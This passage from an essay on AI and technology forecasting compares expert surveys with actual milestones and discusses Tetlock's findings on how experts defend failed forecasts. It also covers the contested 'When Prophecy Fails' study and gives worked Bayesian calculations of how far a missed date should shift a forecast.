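| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
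| Prove a theorem fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | May 2026, if OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture counts |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander was amazed by the 2016 group's forecasts. By his count, six milestones came before the group's median dates and six came after, so the forecasts showed no consistent bias. That verdict is a little too generous, because his table for the 2022 survey lists two of the six early arrivals, transcribing speech in many accents and building a 3D model from a video, as not yet achieved.

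The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came early and none came late. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the experts had given them even a 10% chance. Three had already happened when the experts answered, but the survey still asked about them because Grace had kept the old questions so that the surveys would match. Those questions could have confused the experts, but ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the experts' median forecasts had put four to ten years away. The experts also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between predicted and actual order.

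Alexander suspected that many respondents had chosen a wait that sounded reasonable. In the six years between the two surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later. Someone who always says "in about six years" will look accurate if asked six years before the event, but not if asked three months before it. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 the experts' median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation instead.

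The largest error concerned mathematics. If OpenAI's result counts, it came forty years before the 2016 median and eleven years before the 2022 one. The result was a surprise, but a 2066 median is consistent with some chance of early success. Someone with that median who thought the chance was the same every year would have given about a 13% chance of success by 2026. The experts had already moved their forecast much earlier by 2022, when they also brought forward their date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027.

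Skilled general forecasters made a similar mistake. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) gave AI an average 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

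Metaculus has a better record, at least on yes-or-no questions. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 such questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts were more accurate than a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but the improvement on AI questions was about 70% as large as on questions in general. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site's questions about it may have been harder.

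### Forecasting one year ahead

Forecasters do much better over short periods when they can extend an existing trend. In early 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The group was unusually optimistic, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Most had heard about the survey through the social network X or an AI newsletter.

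| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
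| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly accurate, and the one for mathematics was almost perfect. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse, with some too high and others too low. The revenue question included an out-of-date starting figure, which explains part of the error. But even if the forecasters had started from the right figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have reached only $19 billion. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for models helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did.

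People who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher scores on some of the tests than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. A good record over one year is therefore weak evidence that either group is right about when human-level machines will arrive.

### What Dreyfus got right

Individual sceptics have also had to explain failed forecasts, and have done so in much the same ways as optimists. Levy had changed his mind about chess computers by 1979, while Brooks still disputes whether Waymo's San Francisco taxis count against him. Some early critics set no date. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, which he thought machines could not have. Millions of people now rely on machine translation, so the practical part of his claim, that machines could not translate, has failed.

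Hubert Dreyfus was more accurate. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he described a repeating pattern in which AI researchers had an early success, made ambitious claims, ran into unexpected difficulties and ended up disappointed. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way, and it did. He also identified several of the difficulties: human language is ambiguous, people rely on context to understand it, and they recognise objects largely through unconscious processes.

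Armstrong and colleagues point out how hard it would have been to know at the time that Dreyfus was right. He was a philosopher with no background in AI, and a sensible outsider would have trusted the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, who were leading experts and had written a careful, well-structured proposal in 1955. Muehlhauser had expected Dreyfus's report to be poor, but after reading it he judged the criticisms largely correct "for roughly the right reasons". He found that AI researchers had hardly replied to it, and had often misrepresented its arguments when they did.

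In his 1965 report, Dreyfus often wrote, too broadly, that something was impossible for a "digital computer", although he made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Read literally, some of those claims have failed, because language models run on digital computers and usually handle ambiguous sentences well. On the narrower reading, which is fair because it comes from the report itself, he was largely right, since these models learn from vast numbers of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

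### What the samples leave out

People repeat predictions that turn out to be ridiculous or brilliant. An engineer who said in 1990 that chips would keep improving for another few years was right, but nobody would include that in a list of famous forecasts. A search of old books and articles will therefore find too few unremarkable predictions, both right and wrong. Nobody knows how many of each are missing, so the hit rate can't be corrected for them.

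Optimists are also easier to find than sceptics. Muehlhauser noted that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention when human-level AI would arrive, and that researchers who thought it was far off had less reason to write about it. AI Impacts found that people tend to give dates about a decade later in surveys than similar people do in public statements. Even sceptics who take a public position may go unrecorded. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the database counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction, but not Kapor's.

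Japan's surveys and Grace's avoid much of this problem because the organisers fixed the list of questions before anyone knew the answers. Collections of expired dates for human-level AI can't avoid it, because as long as human-level AI has not arrived, every forecast that it would arrive by some past date has failed, and every forecast that it would not has succeeded. This was true in 1970 and would still be true the day before it arrived, so the optimists' failures cannot show how far away it is.

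## Why do people defend a forecast that has failed?

Simon, Musk and Hinton all explained their missed dates, but none had put a number on his confidence beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much the misses changed their beliefs. Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking specialists in world politics for forecasts and how sure they were of them, then going back to them once the outcome was clear.

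### Almost right, but never almost wrong

The second study in Tetlock's *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998) used forecasts that specialists had made about particular countries. In 1988, some experts on the Soviet Union wrongly predicted that the Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. In 1988 and 1989, some experts on South Africa wrongly expected white minority rule to continue or grow harsher.

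Many of the mistaken experts told Tetlock that they had nearly been right. The Soviet specialists pointed to August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power and failed within days. They said their forecast would have come true if the coup had succeeded. The South Africa specialists argued that their forecast could easily have come true if F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela had not happened to be leading the two sides.

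In his other study, Tetlock asked about near misses that threatened an expert's theory. Some experts believed that states always unite against one that grows too powerful, so Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock asked them to suppose that the German air force had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations and won the Battle of Britain. These experts resisted the idea more than others did. They most commonly replied that a German victory would not have changed the outcome of the war.

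Tetlock also measured the experts' "need for closure", a preference for quick, firm answers. They rated eight statements on a nine-point scale, including "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently". Experts who scored high on a combined measure of this trait and simple thinking were the most likely to reject near misses that threatened their theories and to accept near misses that rescued their forecasts. One person could honestly hold both opinions about two different events, but bias is the likelier explanation when the same kind of expert keeps blaming chance for failed forecasts while denying that chance could have led to events that contradicted the theory.

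By 2005, when Tetlock published the book *Expert Political Judgment*, he had catalogued seven such defences. LeCompte lists them in a chapter-by-chapter review of the same title. Technology forecasters have used most of them or similar ones.

| Defence | Closest example from technology |
| --- | --- |
| The test was not a fair one | Simon said he had expected far more effort to go into computer chess. |
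| An outside shock intervened | ITER's managers cited the pandemic when they moved first operation to 2034. |
| It nearly happened | Musk said Tesla could have made its coast-to-coast drive with code written specially for the trip. |
| Only the timing was wrong | Hinton said he had been right about the direction of radiology. |
| The subject is too unpredictable | Yudkowsky, after conceding that his early dates were wrong, called naming particular years harmful. |
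| It was the right mistake to make | Simon argued that bold predictions galvanise a field. |
| It was bad luck | A forecaster who gave 90% could say that the other 10% happened. |

In a 1999 follow-up paper, Tetlock reported that experts who were more confident to begin with used more defences. After a failed forecast, those who relied heavily on defences tended to stay confident, while those who did not tended to become less confident. A good defence may have given experts less reason to change their minds, but experts who were already determined not to change them would also have looked for defences, so the finding doesn't show that the defences preserved their confidence.

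Tetlock himself warned against treating every defence as "transparently defensive post hocery". Each kind of defence is sometimes true. The pandemic did happen, Congress did withhold the money that the American fusion planners had asked for, and the coup in Moscow may have come close to succeeding. A fair check is whether forecasters allow their rivals the same excuse. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, another review of the book, the experts often said that a near miss should not count against them, but almost none of them extended this to other people who had predicted something that didn't happen.

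### How much should they have changed their minds?

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for almost twenty years. He typically asked them how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. He also sorted the experts by how they thought into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", names he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. The foxes, who know many small things, distrust grand theories and change their minds more easily, forecast better than the hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere.

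He then compared how much each expert's beliefs changed with how much they should have changed under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The calculation requires three estimates from the expert: how confident the expert is in his own view of the situation, how likely the event is if that view is right, and how likely it is if that view is wrong.

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in his view. He thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening if he is right and a 30% chance if he is wrong, so the chance that it does not happen is 10% if he is right and 70% if he is wrong. If it does not happen, his confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 36%, a drop of about 44 percentage points.

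After a failed forecast, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs instead became more confident. After a successful forecast, hedgehogs made about 80% of the required change and foxes 60%, so hedgehogs were not slow to learn in general. The next table applies these averages to the invented expert, who gets one forecast wrong and then a similar one right.

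| Confidence in own view | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After the failure | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| After the later success | 63% | 69% | 85% |

The failure was stronger evidence than the success, so the hedgehog's confidence should have ended well below where it began, but it ended higher. Someone who learns at these rates can be wrong half the time for a whole career and grow steadily more confident in a mistaken theory, without ever refusing outright to look at the evidence.

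The benchmark is only as reliable as the numbers that experts supplied. Some probably answered the questionnaire off the top of their heads, and an expert who later ignores a careless number is not necessarily refusing to learn. Collins reports that few experts spontaneously considered what would happen if their own view was mistaken, so the third number, their estimate for that case, may have been the least considered. The benchmark also makes no allowance for legitimate excuses. If an outside shock prevented the event, its absence is weaker evidence against the expert's theory than the original numbers implied. Tetlock tried giving experts partial credit for near misses, and LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments would have made hedgehogs as accurate as foxes.

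Faulty memory also made it harder for experts to learn from their forecasts. Many remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Hedgehogs did this more. Simon's looser wording of 1994 and Minsky's claim to have been a realist in 1970 may therefore have been honest mistakes. A forecaster who sincerely remembers being right sees no error to admit, which is one reason to check the original text.

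Stubbornness harms a group's average forecast less than it harms its members' individual forecasts. Tetlock found that averaging the forecasts of hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, gave about the same accuracy as averaging those of foxes, who draw on many. The hedgehogs' extreme errors went in different directions and partly cancelled out. Averaging can therefore help a field whose members disagree strongly, but not one whose members share the same big idea, since their errors would all go in the same direction.

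### The flood that never came

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes how a failed prediction affected a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them before it came. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to share its beliefs.

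Neither the saucers nor the flood arrived. Early that morning Martin announced that, according to a new message, her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning most reporters away now contacted the press themselves. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that committed believers who have one another's support will hold a failed belief more firmly and try harder to recruit others. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they believe conflicts with what they know or do. The book became a classic, and scholars have used its theory to explain the spread of early Christianity.

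Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's account is largely false. The book's claim that the group recruited more after the prophecy failed depends on the group having recruited little beforehand. The book says that apparently no recipient published a long warning from Martin's follower Charles Laughead, but a magazine had printed it in September 1954. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken, one of the psychologists studying the group, wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing".

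The psychologists also judged similar events differently. In early December Martin and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, which the book treats as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, which the book presents as an example of energetic recruiting.

The infiltrators influenced the group as well. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. She wrote the message saying the flood had been cancelled only after he came back and said his doubts had gone. Because an observer prompted this rationalisation, it isn't evidence of what believers do when left alone.

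Kelly's evidence about what happened afterwards is good but not quite as strong as he suggests. He says that Martin recanted, but she told a flying-saucer magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", though on the night she had repeatedly sent her followers outside to meet the saucers. She was denying the forecast rather than admitting that it had failed. Laughead reinterpreted it, telling the magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife, Lillian, ever formally recanted, and he accepts that some members kept up the new story for several days.

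The group did break up, but by then Martin was fleeing the threat of a mental hospital, and Festinger and his colleagues blamed such outside pressure for the collapse. Kelly's best answer is that Martin later attracted new followers as Sister Thedra, and they compiled her teachings into 24 volumes in which she neither defends the prophecy nor mentions the message that replaced it. She had a willing audience by then, so her silence suggests she no longer believed in either.

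The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes a reply from Aaron Gulyas, a historian of belief in UFOs. He thinks that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. Kelly responds that the psychologists had set a stricter standard, under which only continued belief in this particular prophecy would count. Both are right about the facts, since the believers dropped the date but kept the worldview behind it. Technologists do the same when they abandon a deadline but still expect the technology to arrive.

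Gulyas also doubts that a flawed case study undermines the theory of cognitive dissonance, which seems fair because the theory rests mostly on later experiments. Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who studies dissonance, has complained that a New Yorker article on the controversy left out experts' objections to the criticism, but his complaint is about the magazine, not Kelly's archival evidence. The later experiments have problems too. *When Replication Fails* discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat a central one, in which people argue against their own opinion and are supposed to change it to match, and that attempt failed.

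### Are technology forecasters like failed prophets?

Kelly's companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), argues more broadly that scholars of new religions have mostly studied groups that survived failed prophecies, since a group that dissolves within weeks leaves few records and nobody to interview. His argument challenges those scholars' general view that groups survive such failures.

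This bias can be large. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world and 20 still exist after the date passes. If scholars find half of the surviving groups but only one in twenty of those that dissolved, they will study ten survivors and four dissolved groups, and conclude that about 70% of groups survive.

Kelly also found errors in the cases that scholars had collected. An influential 1985 review had listed five groups that survived a failed prophecy, including Martin's. Kelly says that two of the five disbanded immediately, another lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. He concludes that the most common outcome is the end of the group, and that groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on one person's revelations.

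People who compare technology forecasters to failed prophets usually mean that a missed date makes believers more fervent. If Kelly is right, the most famous case does not show this, and prophets' followers more often drift away. In that case, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose last deadlines passed without any apparent review, resembles a typical failed prophecy more than Musk does. AI research survived its founders' missed dates, but it also had useful programs, students and research problems that did not depend on any predicted date, so it would be a mistake to call its survival cultish.

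Martin's followers also had no partial success to point to, whereas chess programs improved for decades after Simon's deadline. A community with measurable progress can reasonably keep its goal and drop its date. It should still lower its confidence in whoever supplied the date, but Tetlock's results give reason to doubt that it will lower it enough. Those results come from recorded forecasts by individual experts, so they don't depend on what happened in Martin's group.

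### What a bold date pays

Forecasters may also defend a date because it is worth money. Suppose investors expect a robotaxi business to be worth $100 billion when it arrives, and they discount the future by 10% a year. The business is worth about $91 billion to them today if they expect it in one year, but only about $39 billion if they expect it in ten. A chief executive who admitted to a nine-year delay would wipe out more than half of that value, even if nobody doubted that the business would come. Some of Tesla's investors evidently thought the schedule mattered, since they sued over it.

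Research funding creates a similar motive. Helion gave its 2024 date while announcing new funding, and Patrick Winston admitted in 1982 that AI researchers had exaggerated when money was short. These cases show that the motive existed, but not how much extra money an earlier date brought in, because Helion never tried to raise the same sum with a later one.

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, reports that better-known experts in Tetlock's data had a mild tendency to forecast worse, and LeCompte reports that overconfident ones were more prominent in the media. Journalists may seek out bold forecasters, or fame may make forecasters bold. These were political experts, however, and the pattern might be weaker among engineers, who can become famous for something they built.

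Concern for reputation does not always favour bold forecasts. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed mathematically that an expert who wants to be seen as well informed typically does not report his private evidence truthfully when his audience will compare the forecast with the outcome.

Pressure to be right can produce timid forecasts that hide information, much as pressure to be noticed can produce rash ones. In an invented example, everyone gives a new reactor a 20% chance of working by 2035. An engineer has private results from a kind of test that is right 70% of the time, and they suggest that the reactor will work. She should now put the chance at about 37%. If people ask her only for a yes or a no, she is still more likely to look right by saying no, so nobody learns of her encouraging results. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this kind of incentive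 in a laboratory experiment with forecasters who had a reputation to protect.

Forecasters have to defend a failed forecast only if somebody checks it. Tetlock described pundits as having "close-to-zero accountability", in a passage quoted in *book review expert political judgment* (2019). He wrote that anyone comfortable with that arrangement would have to be "exceptionally honest or masochistic" to volunteer for scoring. A distant deadline reduces accountability further, because a 60-year-old who promises something in thirty years gets attention now and may never have to answer for the prediction. Even so, Armstrong and Sotala found only weak evidence that forecasters choose their dates for this reason.

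Money and fame also can't explain Tetlock's main result. His experts were filling in a survey with little at stake and, as Collins points out, no risk of public shaming. LeCompte adds that how much experts cared about impact rather than accuracy was unrelated to how well they forecast. The hedgehogs still changed their beliefs by only a fifth as much as their own estimates implied they should.

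## How far should a missed date move a forecast?

Tetlock could calculate how far his experts should have changed their minds because they had given him the three numbers that Bayes' rule requires. For a missed date, the calculation needs the probability the forecaster gave to each year, so two people who gave the same median date can be right to revise their forecasts by very different amounts when it passes.

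### Removing the years that have passed

Let F(t) be the chance that a forecaster originally gave of the technology arriving by time t. If it has not arrived by time s, the forecaster can cross out every possible future in which it came earlier. Those futures had a combined chance of F(s), so the rest had 1 − F(s). The futures in which it arrives between s and t had F(t) − F(s). Waiting has not made any of the surviving futures more likely relative to the others, so the forecaster should keep their proportions and scale them up to total 100%:

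New chance of arrival by t = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The invented AGI forecast in the first section gave an 8% chance of arrival in 2026 and a 58% chance by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without AGI, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls to (58 − 8) / (100 − 8), or about 54%. This assumes the forecaster learned nothing else during the year. In practice, other news may change the forecast much more than the missed date does.

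If the date that passed was the median, F(s) is 50%, and the new chance reaches 50% when F(t) is 75%. The forecaster should therefore make the old 75% date the new median. In the invented forecast, the median would move from the end of 2029 to the end of 2035.

### Three forecasts with the same median

Suppose three forecasters all give a median of 20 years, and 20 years pass without the technology.

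A forecaster might think that the hazard rate, the chance that the technology arrives in the next year if it hasn't already, is always about 3.4%. The median arrival date then stays 20 years away however long the technology has failed to arrive, so this forecaster can say "20 years away" for a century without inconsistency. But at that rate, the chance of waiting more than 100 years was only about 3% at the outset, so by then the forecaster should doubt the 3.4%.

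Another forecaster thinks the remaining work is fairly predictable and uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on year 20 with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the technology hasn't arrived by year 20, the old 75% date becomes the new median, about 3.4 years away. If it still hasn't arrived by year 30, the same calculation gives a median wait of only 1.4 more years. But the forecaster had put the chance of waiting past year 30 at about 2%, so they would do better to question the curve than to predict that the technology will arrive the following year.

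The last forecaster thinks the hazard rate is constant but does not know what it is. This forecaster's prior, or belief before seeing the evidence, is an exponential distribution with a mean of 5% a year, which makes low rates more likely than high ones. If the rate is h, the chance of no arrival in t years is e^(−ht). Averaging this over the prior, whose density is 20e^(−20h), gives 20 / (20 + t). That is one half at year 20 and one quarter at year 60. After 20 years without an arrival, the median wait has therefore doubled from 20 years to 40, because those years are evidence that the rate is low.

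| Forecast | Chance of arrival in year 1 | Chance in year 21, if not before | Median further wait after 20 empty years | After 30 empty years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, known hazard rate | 3.4% | 3.4% | 20 years | 20 years |
| Bell curve | Almost 0% | 16% | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Constant, unknown hazard rate | 4.8% | 2.4% | 40 years | 50 years |

If the hazard rate is unknown, the median further wait equals the original median plus the time that has passed. If the original median was short, the time that has passed soon makes up most of the total. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, remembers fusion forecasts following this pattern during his 60 years in plasma physics. The reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. He suspects that optimism produced these dates, and he was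 recalling briefings rather than counting forecasts. But a forecaster who began with a short median and was unsure of the hazard rate could have honestly given the same answers.

A predicted date that keeps moving back is also poor evidence that a technology will never come. According to Turchi, people used to say that electric rocket propulsion was always 30 years away, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it.

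### Two theories at once

Many forecasters are unsure which of several theories is right. Suppose one of them gives a 70% chance to the theory that existing methods are nearly good enough, with a median wait of 5 years, and 30% to the theory that researchers are missing something basic, with a median wait of 50. Each theory implies a constant hazard rate, about 13% a year for the fast one and 1.4% for the slow one. The overall median is about 8 years.

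Now suppose ten years pass without the technology. The chance of waiting that long was 25% under the fast theory and about 87% under the slow one. Multiplying each chance by the theory's original weight gives 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 for the fast theory and 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.261 for the slow one. The fast theory's share of the total therefore falls from 70% to about 40%.

| Empty years | Weight on the fast theory | Chance of arrival in the next year | Median further wait |
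| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 9.5% | 8 years |
| 10 | 40% | 6.0% | 18 years |
| 20 | 16% | 3.2% | 37 years |

In the first ten years, the median date moves from year 8 to year 28, or two years per year. That is twice as fast as the date of ITER's first operation slipped, although the forecaster has not changed either theory. The shift would be evasion if the forecaster had thought of the slow theory only after the fast one began to fail. To answer a critic who suspects this, the forecaster can show that the original forecast included both theories and their weights.

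### Drawers, keys and buses

People are bad at this kind of calculation even in simple cases. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked students about a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely. The searcher opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing.

The easiest way to solve the problem is to treat the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra drawers that the searcher cannot open. After four empty drawers, six equally likely places remain, and four of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%. Falk and colleagues call these chances the long-term and short-term "hope functions".

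Of 61 students, 35 realised that long-term hope falls and 27 that short-term hope rises, but only 12 realised both. None calculated the numbers correctly. The most common mistake was to hold one of the two chances constant. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Some were trying to avoid the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. But finding a drawer empty changes the chance that the letter is in the others, whereas coin tosses don't affect each other.

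The researchers then gave other students a version with ten drawers, two of them locked. In the larger of two surveys, 56% of the answers were correct. But none of the 163 people in the two surveys went on to solve a matching problem about a late bus that might have stopped running for the night. Waiting for a technology is more like waiting for the bus than like searching the desk. Experts might do better than students, but these results are a good reason to write the calculation down.

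The desk also helps explain when a year without an arrival should raise hope for the next one. Each empty drawer leaves fewer places to look, so hope for the next drawer rises, as the yearly chance of arrival does under the bell curve. Falk and colleagues contrast this with a drunk man trying keys in the dark. He may try the same key again, so each failure should make him less hopeful about both the next key and the whole bunch. Researchers who say they must be close because they have ruled out so many approaches assume that their search is like the desk. This is reasonable only if they know roughly how many approaches there are.

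### What one miss is worth as evidence

A missed date can also change how much readers should trust the forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gave a technology a 40% chance of arriving by a certain year, another gave it 5%, and it did not arrive by then. The first had given this outcome a 60% chance and the second 95%, so the evidence favours the second by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the second a 61% chance of being the one who is right.

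If the technology had arrived, the evidence would have favoured the first forecaster by 0.40 / 0.05, or 8 to 1. Sceptics therefore gain a little credit from each period that passes without an arrival, but can lose much more from a single arrival. This sceptic would need seven such periods, for unrelated technologies, to reach odds of more than 20 to 1, and one arrival would cancel the gain from more than four of them.

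The ratio is far larger for a confident forecaster. If the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology meant 95% by "almost certainly" for 2020, the missed date is 19 to 1 evidence in favour of a sceptic who said 5%.

Even decades without AI may do little to show which of two pessimistic theories is right. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined tossing a weighted coin each year to decide whether AI arrives. A coin with a 10% chance of producing AI each year would have only a 0.3% chance of producing none in the 56 years since the Dartmouth workshop. That figure rises to 57% for a coin with a 1% annual chance, and to nearly 100% for a coin with a one-in-a-million annual chance. The 56 years without AI are therefore strong evidence against the 10% coin, but they favour the one-in-a-million coin over the 1% coin by less than 2 to 1.

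In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets, people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If this applies to technology forecasts, readers will make too much of a miss when the forecaster gave a 40% chance, and too little when the forecaster said "almost certainly".

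### Why an honest median can keep receding

A rational forecaster should not expect their probability to rise or fall on average. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, someone who is certain they will believe 50% next year should believe 50% now.

The invented AGI forecast follows this rule. At the start of 2026, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 is 58%. There is an 8% chance that it arrives during 2026, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 92% chance that it does not, which would lower the forecast to about 54%. The weighted average of these two outcomes is 58%, but readers see only the reductions as long as AGI does not arrive.

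| Last empty year | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 58% | End of 2029 |
| 2026 | 54% | Mid-2030 |
| 2027 | 44% | Spring 2032 |
| 2028 | 31% | Spring 2034 |
| 2029 | 16% | End of 2035 |

The median moves six years later over four years, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI has not arrived. Unlike the probability for a fixed year, the median date does not have to stay the same on average. The forecasts would end if the technology arrived, so a published series for an unfinished technology covers only years without an arrival. Its median will tend to move later unless encouraging news offsets the effect of those years.

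A probability that stays the same may need more explanation than one that falls. Three years without AGI would alone have lowered this forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2030 from 58% to 31%. To justify staying at 58%, the forecaster would need other evidence that was about three times as likely if AGI were going to arrive by then as if it were not.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a similar case in politics. A candidate will win if she makes no gaffes before the election and lose otherwise. If the chance of a gaffe is one half in each of the last three weeks, her chance of winning starts at 12.5% and doubles after each week without one. Someone who studied only the winners would see observers becoming more hopeful every week and might wrongly conclude that they had been too gloomy.

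### Tests for irrational revisions

The economist Nordhaus (1987) used these ideas in *Forecasting Efficiency* to test whether real forecasters' earlier revisions predicted their later ones. If forecasters use all the information they have, a cut this month should not make another cut next month more likely. Suppose a forecaster at 60% hears news that justifies 40%, but moves down by only 5 points a month. Anyone who knows this habit can predict the last three cuts after seeing the first.

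Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 cases. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 revisions and found that forecasters took in new information slowly. The pattern suggested that forecasters disliked large, sudden changes because these would look inconsistent. People who forecast AI could have the same motive, since newspapers report their revisions as reversals.

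Applied to AI timelines, this test should use forecasts of many milestones, including some that AI has already reached. If it uses only one milestone that AI has not reached, each year that passes without it lowers the chance of reaching it by a fixed date, so even a perfectly rational forecaster's reductions would look predictable.

Augenblick and Rabin test whether forecasters change their minds too much. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty. If p changes to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q), which averages zero because a rational forecaster's q averages p.

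For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, for a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

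The researchers applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers moved their probabilities 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, which suggests a lasting habit. Nordhaus's economists moved their forecasts too little. The difference may come from the topics or the forecasters, but it also fits the finding that people overreact to weak evidence, since volunteers who follow the news closely see a lot of weak evidence.

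This test can identify a forecaster who swings back and forth, but a single calm series is not enough to show that a forecaster moved too little. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2030, the invented forecast for that date will have a total movement of only about 0.08, compared with an average of 0.24 over all possible outcomes. The average is higher because it includes futures in which AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%.

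The test also does not work on a list of expected dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational person if nobody knows the range of possible outcomes. An expected arrival date can move by decades when the chance of a very late arrival changes slightly. A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, so large swings back and forth are suspicious even without further information. A critic can therefore learn more from a forecaster's repeated probabilities for 2030 than from a list of expected dates.

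### Davidson's priors for AGI

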